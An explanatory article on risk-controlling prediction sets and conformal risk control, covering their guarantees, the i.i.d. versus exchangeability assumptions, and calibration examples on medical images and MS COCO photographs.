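# Risk-controlling prediction sets: how error control is guaranteed for learned predictors, and what happens when the data change

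## What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

A risk-controlling prediction set (RCPS) is a statistical wrapper for a trained machine-learning model. The wrapped model returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and the sets are large enough that their average error on future cases stays below a level the user chose beforehand. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. It works with any model and requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. It does require labelled examples that were not used in training and that come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on.

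### A classifier that returns several diagnoses

Bates and colleagues begin with a classifier for MRI scans, each of which belongs to one of several diagnostic categories. The classifier estimates a probability for each category. An ordinary system would report only the most probable one, which is a poor rule when some mistakes are far worse than others. In their example, missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a "normal" has a loss of 0.1. Suppose the classifier gives a scan a 90% probability of being normal and a 2% probability of showing a stroke. The expected loss from leaving "normal" out of the answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the expected loss from leaving out "stroke" is 0.02 × 100 = 2. Stroke therefore takes priority over "normal" for inclusion in the answer, even though "normal" is 45 times as probable.

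A prediction set is such an answer: a set of candidate diagnoses in place of a single one. The loss is the error of one prediction set on one case, here 100 if the patient had a stroke and the set does not contain "stroke", and 0 if the set contains the true diagnosis. The risk is the average of the loss over the whole distribution of patients. With $X$ for the scan, $Y$ for the true diagnosis, $\mathcal{T}(X)$ for the set and $L$ for the loss,

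$$R(\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \mathcal{T}(X))\big].$$

The true risk can't be computed directly because the distribution is unknown. The method estimates it from calibration data, which are labelled scans kept out of training and used only to decide how large the sets must be. A parameter $\lambda$ controls the size of the sets. Raising $\lambda$ can add diagnoses to a set but never removes any. Adding diagnoses never increases the loss, and at the largest $\lambda$ the risk is zero. Calibration picks one value, $\hat\lambda$, using an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the calibration data that is very probably at least as large as the true risk.

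### Alpha, delta and the unlucky calibration set

The value $\hat\lambda$ depends on which scans happened to land in the calibration set. Another draw of scans would give another $\hat\lambda$, and with it another risk. A promise that the risk stays below some level therefore cannot hold with certainty, and the definition needs two numbers. The user picks a risk level $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The calibrated predictor is an $(\alpha, \delta)$-risk-controlling prediction set if

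$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\mathcal{T}_{\hat\lambda}) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022) distinguishes two sources of randomness in this guarantee. The risk $R$ is an average over new test cases, while the probability that $R$ is controlled is taken over calibration sets, so control fails only when the calibration sample is unlucky.

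Suppose the loss is 1 when the set misses the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. A hundred hospitals that serve the same population each collect their own calibration set and calibrate the same classifier. In expectation, at least ninety of them get a system that misses the true diagnosis in no more than one patient in ten over the long run. The rest may exceed that rate, and the definition doesn't limit by how much. A hospital can't tell from its calibration data whether it is one of them. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value of $\delta$. There is no such default for $\alpha$, because it depends on the scale of the loss. If a missed stroke has a loss of 100, a risk level of 1 still allows a missed stroke in one patient out of a hundred.

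### What an average leaves open

Bates and colleagues write that a doctor could safely exclude the diagnoses outside the set. That is a fair reading over many patients, but it is too strong for an individual patient because $\alpha$ limits only the average miss rate. If nine patients in ten belong to a group with a miss rate of 5%, and the tenth belongs to a group with a miss rate of 50%, the overall rate is 9.5% and the guarantee at $\alpha = 0.1$ holds. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses the related concern that a clinical system may do well on average and still fail catastrophically on a non-negligible share of cases. It replaces the average with measures that give more weight to the worst losses.

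A guarantee for every individual is provably out of reach. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that if the inputs vary continuously and the answer is a real number, any procedure that promises coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at each exact value of the input, whatever the distribution, must return an interval of infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof adds a tiny spike to the distribution, so that at one particular input $x$ the answer is some arbitrary $y$. A finite sample will almost never contain that input, so the procedure cannot detect the spike and must include $y$ in case it is there. The same argument applies to every $y$.

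Error can also be controlled within groups that are fixed in advance, provided each group appears many times in the calibration data. One can calibrate separately within each group, or control several risks together. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) cites a radiotherapy example in which Fischer and colleagues used RCPS to limit, for several spatial subgroups at once, the expected share of voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D image) whose true dose fell outside its interval. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, bound the error rate within each of two classes, again with high probability over the data, by letting the classifier abstain on uncertain cases. They point out that a pooled error rate can be small even when the rate is large in a class that contributes few decisions. The plain $(\alpha, \delta)$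 definition does not guarantee control within groups unless the user builds it in.

The guarantee also doesn't cover usefulness. A system that lists every diagnosis for every patient has zero risk and satisfies the definition. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that with the closely related conformal methods, if the model's scores are random noise, the sets become random samples of the possible labels, just big enough to reach the target. The guarantee still holds when the model is bad, but the sets are larger.

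### Tolerance regions and conformal prediction

The two-number promise is much older than machine learning. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace it to work on tolerance limits by Wilks in 1941 and Wald in 1943. The task was to take $n$ independent measurements of a quantity and return a region that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, contains at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the population. It involved no input variables or predictive model. For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the region must contain at least 90% of the population with at least 99% confidence.

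Researchers later applied such regions to predictive models, including deep neural networks, and often called the guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A PAC prediction set is an RCPS whose loss is 1 when the true answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. Bates and colleagues extended the guarantee to any loss that cannot increase as the set grows, such as one that penalizes some errors more than others or one that measures the fraction of a tumour missed.

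RCPS also builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. Like RCPS, the most common form, split conformal prediction, holds out calibration data and turns a model's scores into sets. RCPS borrowed the idea of a nested family of sets from conformal prediction, but its guarantee comes from tolerance regions and differs in an important way from the conformal guarantee.

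### Guaranteed on average, or guaranteed with high probability

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new case's true answer lies in its set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalised this to other losses:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y_{n+1}, \mathcal{T}_{\hat\lambda}(X_{n+1}))\big] \le \alpha.$$

The average here is over both the $n$ calibration examples and the new case. There is no $\delta$ because good and bad calibration sets offset one another in that average.

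For split conformal prediction with i.i.d. data and $n$ calibration examples, long-run coverage varies across calibration sets. It exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$ if no two scores tie and $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and nearly half of all calibration sets lead to coverage below 90%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls below one point. Running the same procedure with 999 examples at a stricter level, about 0.088 instead of 0.1, turns the average guarantee into a high-probability one with $\delta = 0.1$.

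Experiments with conformal risk control gave similar results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several labelled objects in each, and calibrated on 4,000 images to miss at most 10% of the objects on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk averaged 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The measured risk must have exceeded 0.1 in a large share of the splits, though some of the spread is noise from the 1,000 test images.

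Full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer and sets no calibration data aside, can do far worse. Bian and Barber proved that, for some learning algorithms, it gives almost no coverage on a fraction of roughly $\alpha$ of the data sets and almost complete coverage on the others. The average coverage is still correct, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ about one user in ten has a system that is nearly always wrong.

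The high-probability guarantee requires more data. In the comparison by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, the gap between the achieved risk and $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for conformal risk control, but only to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for RCPS, so RCPS sets tend to be larger than necessary. The high-probability guarantee also doesn't imply that the average risk is at most $\alpha$. With losses between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, an RCPS could in principle have a risk of 0.1 on 90% of calibration sets and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.19. Someone who calibrates once and relies on the result for years has good reason to want the high-probability guarantee, but someone who recalibrates every week may well prefer the average guarantee and smaller sets.

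### Independent, or merely exchangeable

The two guarantees also rest on different assumptions. Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if each example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Data are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Each example in an exchangeable sequence still has the same distribution, as *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes.

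Conformal methods need only exchangeability, because their proofs rest on symmetry. Conformal risk control picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration data and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The rule in effect adds the new case to the pile and assumes the worst about it. The resulting $\hat\lambda$ is at least as large as the value one would choose after seeing all $n+1$ losses. At that ideal value the $n+1$ losses average at most $\alpha$, and under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any member of the pile, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$ too. Nothing in the argument requires the calibration average to be close to the true risk.

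Bates and colleagues' RCPS theorem requires an i.i.d. sample. Their confidence bounds come from concentration inequalities, which limit how far the average of many independent losses can stray from its expected value. Angelopoulos and colleagues state in their textbook that exchangeability alone does not ensure this concentration, and that a high-probability guarantee is then impossible. Applied papers often name exchangeability as the assumption behind both methods. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, is more precise. It assumes i.i.d. documents for its two error controls together and adds that the one using conformal risk control would need only exchangeability.

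### One hidden coin

In an extreme example of what goes wrong, somebody flips a fair coin before any data arrive and hides the result. If it lands tails, every loss is 0, however small the prediction set. If it lands heads, every loss is 1 unless the set contains all possible labels. For sets that omit any label, the losses are therefore all 0 or all 1, each with probability one half. The data are exchangeable because reordering identical numbers changes nothing, but they are completely dependent because the first loss determines all the others.

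Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 examples and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$. If the coin lands tails, the calibration losses are all zero, a simple upper confidence bound on the risk is about 0.034, and the procedure chooses the smallest sets. If it lands heads, the losses are all one, and the procedure defaults to the full set of labels.

| Coin | Calibration losses | Sets chosen | Risk averaged over the coin | Risk given the coin |
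|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | all 0 | smallest | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heads | all 1 | all labels | 0 | 0 |

If "risk" means the average over all possible outcomes, including those of the coin flip, the smallest sets have a risk of one half, because heads and tails were equally likely. The procedure chooses these sets with probability one half, so the risk exceeds $\alpha$ with probability five times $\delta$. More data would not help, because the thousand zeros look just like a thousand independent draws from a distribution with no errors, and the calibration average is always 0 or 1 and never approaches one half.

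Anyone using the system would object that the coin has already been flipped. If it came up tails, future losses will also be zero, so the small sets are the right choice. In the last column, where the risk is conditional on the coin, the guarantee never fails.

The argument for the coin extends to any infinite exchangeable sequence. By a theorem of de Finetti, such a sequence behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random and i.i.d. data were then drawn from it. Given that distribution, the RCPS theorem applies and the failure probability is at most $\delta$. This is true for every distribution that might have been picked, so it is also true on average over them. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses this step to extend its own PAC guarantees from i.i.d. to exchangeable data. *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables* (Gottschling and Caprio,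 2026) proves the matching concentration result, that the sample average concentrates around the set of means of the possible distributions at the same exponential rate as for i.i.d. data. For the coin, that set contains only 0 and 1, not the overall mean of one half. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) finds the same distinction for a method that estimates the accuracy of language-model answers. Its bound still holds for the conditional accuracy, but the bound for the overall average has an extra term that need not vanish.

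This form of de Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever, so it does not cover the deck of cards. For dependent data such as time series, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) instead assumes directly that calibration averages concentrate and that the test data are nearly decoupled from earlier data.

For a deployed system, then, exchangeability is a good enough assumption in an RCPS paper if "risk" means the risk under the conditions that actually hold, and if those conditions are the same in calibration and in use. The second requirement matters more. If someone flips the coin again between calibration and deployment, as might happen when one hospital calibrates the system and another uses it, there is a one-in-four chance that the system has small sets in a world where small sets always fail. Its expected loss is then 0.25, against a target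 of 0.1. Conformal risk control fails along with RCPS, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old.

Bates and colleagues remark that the guarantee holds even if the model was trained on data from a different distribution, as long as the calibration and test data share one. Similarly, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) treats the trained model as fixed and assumes exchangeability only for the calibration and test examples. A hospital can therefore take a classifier trained on another country's scans, calibrate it on a sample of its own patients, and have a valid guarantee for its patients. If the classifier transfers badly, the hospital will see longer lists of diagnoses.

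## Marking polyps in colonoscopy images: how the sets are calibrated

A polyp is a growth on the lining of the bowel. Some polyps turn into cancer, so doctors look for them with a camera during a colonoscopy, and software that marks polyps in the images could help doctors miss fewer. Bates and colleagues tested risk-controlling prediction sets on this task, among others. The task uses every part of the construction: sets that can grow, a loss that never rises as they grow, a confidence bound on the risk, and a rule that picks one size.

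### From pixel scores to nested sets

The experiment starts from PraNet, an existing neural network for outlining polyps. PraNet gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means the pixel probably belongs to a polyp. Ordinary software would mark all pixels above some threshold, perhaps 0.5, without guaranteeing how much of the polyp is captured.

The RCPS construction keeps the thresholding but leaves the threshold open. For an image $x$ with score map $\hat f(x)$, the prediction set is

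$$\mathcal{T}_\lambda(x) = \{\text{pixels } (i,j) : r(\hat f(x))_{i,j} \ge -\lambda\},$$

where $r$ is an adjustment of the scores. The size parameter $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 0, and the minus sign only makes sure that a larger $\lambda$ means a larger set. At $\lambda = -0.8$ the set contains the pixels that score at least 0.8. At $\lambda = -0.3$ it contains all of those, plus the pixels that score between 0.3 and 0.8. At $\lambda = 0$ it contains the whole image. Sets like these, each of which contains all the smaller ones, are nested.

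The adjustment $r$ is meant to help detect faint polyps. Suppose an image shows two polyps whose highest pixel scores are 0.95 and 0.3. Any threshold above 0.3 misses the second polyp entirely, while a threshold low enough to catch it may also include a lot of background. Bates and colleagues therefore smooth the score map, find its local peaks, draw a box around each one and divide the scores in the box by the highest score there. Both polyps then have a highest score of 1. Because the adjustment doesn't depend on $\lambda$, the sets stay nested.

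### A loss that counts every polyp

An obvious loss would be the share of all polyp pixels in the image that the set misses. But if an image has one polyp of 900 pixels and another of 100, a set that misses the small one completely would have a loss of only 0.1. Bates and colleagues wanted such a mistake to count for more, so they compute the missed share of each polyp separately and then average over the polyps in the image:

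$$L(y, \mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{|h(y)|}\sum_{y' \in h(y)} \frac{|y' \setminus \mathcal{S}|}{|y'|}.$$

Here $y$ is the set of true polyp pixels, $h(y)$ is the list of connected regions they form, and $|y' \setminus \mathcal{S}|$ is the number of pixels of region $y'$ left out of the set $\mathcal{S}$. Missing the small polyp now gives a loss of 0.5. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and adding pixels to the set never increases it.

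Because the risk is an average, it can still be low when the system misses whole polyps. If every image showed two polyps, a system could miss one of them entirely in every fifth image, mark everything else perfectly, and have a risk of exactly 0.1. The guarantee also covers only missed tissue in images that contain a polyp. The loss ignores background pixels included in the set, and it is undefined for an image without a polyp because the formula divides by the number of polyps.

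### Choosing the size

Bates and colleagues pooled 1,781 images from five public collections. In each run, they used 1,000 images for calibration and the rest for testing, and they set both the risk level $\alpha$ and the failure probability $\delta$ to 0.1.

Calibration begins with the average loss on the $n$ calibration images at each value of $\lambda$. This average is the empirical risk, written $\hat R(\lambda)$. It may be lower than the true risk by luck, so the method adds a margin. The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1 can fall below its expected value:

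$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat R(\lambda) \le R(\lambda) - x\big) \le e^{-2nx^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives the upper confidence bound

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 images and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is $\sqrt{2.303/2000}$, or about 0.034. The empirical risk must therefore be below about 0.066 to keep the true risk below 0.1.

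The procedure then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the bound is below $\alpha$ there and at every larger value:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\{\lambda : \hat R^+(\lambda') < \alpha \text{ for all } \lambda' \ge \lambda\}.$$

Some invented figures show how this works:

| Pixels in the set score at least | $\lambda$ | Empirical risk | Upper bound | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.120 | 0.154 | no |
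| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.081 | 0.115 | no |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.064 | 0.098 | yes |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.025 | 0.059 | yes |

If these were the only candidates, the procedure would choose $\lambda = -0.4$. A threshold of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.081 on the calibration images, but with 1,000 images the Hoeffding bound can't rule out a true risk above 0.1. Bates and colleagues use this bound only as an illustration. In practice they recommend tighter bounds, which leave less of the allowed risk unused.

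### Why one confidence bound is enough

This search seems to need a correction for multiple testing, because the bound at each $\lambda$ may fail with probability up to 0.1 and the procedure tries many values of $\lambda$ to find the smallest one that passes. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the failure probability by the number of tests. For 1,000 thresholds, it would raise the Hoeffding margin from 0.034 to 0.068, and the empirical risk would have to be below 0.032.

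RCPS needs no such correction, and the proof is short.

1. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest value of $\lambda$ whose true risk is at most $\alpha$. Nobody knows this number, but it is fixed and does not depend on which images landed in the calibration set.
2. If the risk changes continuously with $\lambda$, the risk at $\lambda^*$ is exactly $\alpha$.
3. Suppose calibration fails, so that the true risk at $\hat\lambda$ is above $\alpha$. Since the risk never rises as $\lambda$ grows, $\hat\lambda$ must be smaller than $\lambda^*$.
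4. The procedure accepts $\hat\lambda$ only if the bound is below $\alpha$ at every larger value too, and $\lambda^*$ is one of those values. The bound at $\lambda^*$ is therefore below $\alpha$, which is the true risk there.
5. So a failure requires the bound to be too low at $\lambda^*$. At any single fixed value, this happens with probability at most $\delta$.

A failure can occur only if the bound at $\lambda^*$ is wrong, so errors in the bounds at other thresholds, however frequent, can't cause one on their own.

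Bates and colleagues remark that continuity is assumed only for convenience. A computer searches a finite grid, so one can replace $\lambda^*$ with the largest grid value whose true risk is above $\alpha$. The search can return an unsafe set only if it accepts that value, which requires the bound on the risk there to be too low.

Step 3 of the proof requires that the risk not rise as the sets grow. The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption only in step 5, to apply Hoeffding's inequality. It would still hold with any other valid upper confidence bound on the deployment risk at each fixed $\lambda$, whatever kind of data the bound came from.

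### What the sets look like, and what they cost

Over repeated random splits of the polyp images, Bates and colleagues found that the sets controlled the risk at the desired level and that the average set was about as large as the average polyp. This is a good result for a network that had not been retrained for the purpose. But random splits of one pool make the calibration and test images alike by design, so a clinic with different equipment or patients would have no guarantee of the same risk control.

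Conformal risk control guarantees the risk level only on average over calibration sets, so it can accept a higher empirical risk than RCPS. With 1,000 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 0.0991, compared with 0.066 for the Hoeffding version of RCPS. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on the same collections with PraNet, using the share of all polyp pixels that were missed as the loss. Over 1,000 splits, the risk on the 781 test images averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. This average is very close to the target of 0.1, as it was for MS COCO.

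Neither guarantee limits how much healthy tissue the sets contain. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, measured this for conformal risk control on polyp images. They calibrated PraNet so that it missed at most 1%, 5% or 10% of the polyp pixels on average. At the 1% target, the share of background pixels that the system marked by mistake reached 80%. Sets this large are of little use to a doctor, although they satisfy the guarantee.

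Part of the problem is that the network learned to score pixels without taking the later guarantee into account. Yeh and colleagues therefore put the calibration step inside the training loop. They split each small batch of training images in two, choose the threshold on one half, and measure false positives on the other. The threshold equals the score of one pixel, so they can calculate how it would move if the network's weights changed, and adjust the weights to reduce false positives. After training, they calibrate again on fresh images to keep the guarantee valid. This training method reduced false positives by 23–42% on average across the three targets, with the share of polyp pixels missed still under control. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same task, followed by calibration, still left very high false-positive rates. These experiments used the average guarantee, but an RCPS threshold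 depends on the scores in much the same way, so training the network like this should shrink RCPS sets too.

### Missing some labels or missing any

The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of network. Bates and colleagues showed this with the MS COCO photographs, each of which may contain several of 80 kinds of object. A network called TResNet estimates a probability for every kind, and the prediction set contains the kinds whose probability exceeds a threshold. The loss is the share of the objects really present that the set leaves out:

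$$L(y, \mathcal{S}) = 1 - \frac{|y \cap \mathcal{S}|}{|y|}.$$

The sets were calibrated on 4,000 images with $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$ and tested on another 1,000. Across 1,000 random splits, the method controlled the risk and gave sets of reasonable size.

A conformal method, run for comparison, counts an image as covered only if the set contains every object in it, and aims to cover 90% of images. Its sets were larger. Suppose a photograph shows five kinds of object and the system finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average it misses 10% of them, which satisfies the missed-share target, but it finds all five only 59% of the time. To find all five in 90% of such photographs, it would have to find each with probability 0.98. Missing even one object fails the stricter test, so the threshold has to be lower for every kind of object in every photograph.

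The conformal baseline in this comparison has only the average guarantee, which tends to give smaller sets than RCPS when the loss is the same. Its sets were still larger, so the choice of loss affected set size more than the kind of guarantee did. A user who needs every object has to accept the larger sets, because sets calibrated with the missed-share loss may miss something in a large fraction of the images.

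### Which candidates go in first

The proof works for any nested family of sets, so a poor choice of family makes the sets larger but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The family can also be built without thresholding single labels. In another experiment, on photographs with 1,000 possible labels, Bates and colleagues arranged the labels in a tree and let the system answer with a broader category when its prediction was uncertain, such as "dog" for a photograph that could show either of two breeds. A larger $\lambda$ moves the answer up the tree. Each category contains all the labels below it, so the sets are nested and the same calibration applies.

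For the general case they propose a greedy construction. It ranks each candidate answer $y$ by the loss from leaving it out multiplied by its estimated probability,

$$\hat\rho_x(y, \mathcal{S}) = L(y, \mathcal{S})\,\hat p(y \mid x).$$

The procedure starts with an empty set and a high cut-off. It lowers the cut-off in small steps, adds every candidate whose product exceeds it, and recalculates the products of the remaining candidates. It stops when the cut-off reaches $-\lambda$. The same reasoning put stroke ahead of "normal" for the MRI scan. Recalculation matters when the loss from leaving out one answer depends on what the set already contains. For example, if the loss measured how far a dog's true breed is from the nearest breed in the set, adding one kind of terrier would reduce the loss from leaving out another.

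Bates and colleagues prove that the greedy sets have the smallest average size among all sets whose risk is equal or lower, provided that each answer has a fixed loss that applies whenever it is missing and that the estimated probabilities are exactly right. Suppose another method has no more risk than the greedy one. Every answer that only the other method includes has a product of loss and probability below the cut-off, and every answer that only the greedy sets include has a product at or above it. The other method must therefore add at least as many answers as it drops, on average, or its risk would be higher.

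In practice the probabilities are estimated, so the theorem is only a guide to design. Bates and colleagues didn't always follow it. In one experiment they gave each of the 1,000 labels a random loss between 0 and 1, but built the sets by thresholding the estimated probability alone. The guarantee still held, as it must, but a ranking that took the losses into account might have given smaller sets.

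The theorem also extends to losses that add up over missed pixels. The best rule includes a pixel if the expected loss from leaving it out is at least $-\lambda$. With the polyp loss, each missed pixel adds one divided by the product of its polyp's size and the number of polyps in the image. A pixel that probably belongs to a small polyp should therefore be included before one that is equally likely to belong to a large polyp. PraNet's scores don't account for polyp size, and rescaling each peak corrects for faintness, not size. Accounting for size may give smaller sets on the polyp data with the same guarantee.

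### When a larger set can increase the loss

Suppose a doctor wants to limit false alarms instead of missed tissue. A natural loss is the share of marked pixels that are not polyp, and the average of this loss is the false discovery rate. If the software marks 100 pixels and 20 are wrong, the loss is 20%. A lower threshold adds another 100 pixels with 5 wrong, and the loss falls to 12.5%. A still lower threshold adds 800 pixels with 700 wrong, and the loss rises to 72.5%. The loss falls and then rises as the set grows, so it is not monotone in $\lambda$.

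Step 3 of the proof fails for such a loss, because an unsafe $\hat\lambda$ can now be larger than $\lambda^*$. The argument for a finite grid still works. The rule of Bates and colleagues accepts a value only if every larger value also passes, so the search must accept the largest unsafe value before it can reach any other unsafe value. This argument doesn't need a bound that holds for all $\lambda$ at once, which Bates and colleagues write they would need without monotonicity. In practice, though, a search that starts with the largest set starts with the whole image, where nearly all the marked pixels are wrong. It fails at once and never reaches the good thresholds.

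Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, solved this by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. Each value $\lambda_j$ on a grid has its own null hypothesis, that the risk at $\lambda_j$ is above $\alpha$. From the calibration data they compute a p-value, a number that is small only with small probability if the hypothesis is true. With Hoeffding's inequality it would be

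$$p_j = e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat R(\lambda_j))^2}$$

whenever the empirical risk is below $\alpha$. This p-value is below $\delta$ exactly when the Hoeffding upper bound is below $\alpha$, so a single test is the same calculation as before. What changes is how the method combines the tests. It has to keep the probability of accepting even one unsafe value below $\delta$.

Bonferroni's correction does this for any loss, but it is very conservative when the grid is fine. The user can often guess beforehand which values are likely to be safe. For false discoveries these are the high thresholds, where the network is most confident. Fixed sequence testing begins at that end, tests each value at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first one that fails. As with RCPS, it needs no correction for the number of tests, because it must accept the first unsafe value in the sequence before it can accept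 any other unsafe value, and it accepts that first one with probability at most $\delta$. The user must fix the order without looking at the calibration data.

If the best starting point isn't clear, the user can start from several, say 20, and test at level $\delta/20$ from each. If the first test fails at every starting point, the method certifies nothing and the user gets no predictor. RCPS always returns a predictor, because its largest set has zero risk.

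On MS COCO, Angelopoulos and colleagues used Learn then Test to keep the false discovery rate below 20%, with 4,000 calibration images and about 1,000 candidate thresholds. Fixed sequence testing could certify considerably more thresholds than Bonferroni. A confidence bound valid for all thresholds at once performed poorly, which they attributed to this being a harder problem than risk control requires. Learn then Test can also handle several risks and several parameters together. In one example, they used three separate thresholds to control how many objects a detector finds, how well it outlines them and how often it includes the right label. A combination of thresholds passes only if it passes the tests for all three risks.

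The Python library MAPIE divides the methods in the same way. According to its guide, *Risk Control*, it uses RCPS to control recall (the share of true labels that the set includes) and Learn then Test to control precision (the share of labels in the set that are correct).

### Non-monotone losses on average

Conformal risk control has a harder time with such losses. It takes the smallest $\lambda$ whose adjusted average loss is at most $\alpha$, without checking the larger values, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in their paper on the method that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, worked out how this depends on the number of candidates. In their version of the counterexample, $m$ values of $\lambda$ are unsafe, with a loss of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently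 of one another. Only the last value is safe. If each unsafe value passes the calibration test with probability $q$, the expected loss is

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-q)^m\big).$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 calibration examples, an unsafe value passes if at most 9 of the 100 losses are 1, which has probability about 0.0023. If there are 10 unsafe values, the expected loss is about 0.005, far below the target of 0.1. If there are 1,000, it is about 0.18, because at least one of them nearly always passes by chance.

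The oldest remedy is to replace the loss at each $\lambda$ with the worst loss at that or any larger value. This makes the loss monotone and restores the guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that it works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone. For the false discovery rate, every threshold would be given a loss at least as high as that of marking the whole image, which is very high.

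Two papers from 2026 avoid changing the loss. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for any loss between 0 and 1 on a grid of $m$ values, the expected loss exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

$$D(m,n) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}},$$

provided that the data are i.i.d. and the last value on the grid has a true risk of at most $\alpha$. With 100 values and 1,000 calibration examples the excess is at most 0.056, and with 10,000 examples it is at most 0.018. The user can subtract this amount from $\alpha$ beforehand, if the last value is safe at the stricter level too. They also show that some distributions really do produce an excess of this order, so no better bound of this kind is possible for the procedure without further assumptions.

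Real images are a much easier case than independent coin flips, because neighbouring thresholds mark nearly the same pixels and so have nearly the same loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses this to bound how much the loss on an example would change, on average, if that example had been part of the calibration set. If the change is at most $\beta$, calibrating at the level $\alpha - \beta$ keeps the expected loss below $\alpha$. For monotone losses $\beta$ is zero, which gives ordinary conformal risk control.

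Angelopoulos returned to marking polyps with PraNet, this time to control the false discovery rate, and used 500 of the 1,798 images for calibration. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.00007, so the results were nearly the same with and without the correction. Learn then Test was more conservative, as expected, because it controls the risk with high probability. The worst-case formula with 100 thresholds and 500 images gives a much larger correction of about 0.08, which would use up most of a 10% target. But the estimate of $\beta$ comes from resampling the calibration data and has not yet been proved reliable. The formula of Aldirawi and colleagues needs no such estimate.

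The approaches were compared on object detection in MS COCO photographs. The loss combined the share of missed objects with a penalty for returning more than three detections, and the target was 0.33. Each of the 3,000 random splits used 2,500 images for calibration and 800 for testing.

| Method | Splits with test risk above 0.33 | Average number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, uncorrected | 48% | 5.1 |
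| Loss made monotone | 2% | 12.6 |
| Level lowered by $D(m,n)$ | 1% | 8.7 |

The 48% in the first row is compatible with a guarantee on average, and the mean risk was close to the target. Estimating $\beta$ by resampling made little difference, with 45% of splits still above 0.33. Comparing the other two rows is more informative, since the risk was rarely above the target in either and the lowered level needed about a third fewer detections.

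However, the theorem doesn't clearly cover the last row. With 200 thresholds and 2,500 images, the correction is about 0.037, so the method in effect calibrated at a level of about 0.29. The theorem then requires the last threshold on the grid to have a true risk of at most 0.29, but its measured risk was about 0.32. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish this condition, and given these figures it probably fails.

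## Protein distances from 35 examples: how many labels the guarantee needs

Bates and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 labelled images in the polyp experiment, but on only 35 examples when they tried the method on protein structures. With so few examples, the bounds that hold for every sample size were not useful, so the researchers used an approximation instead.

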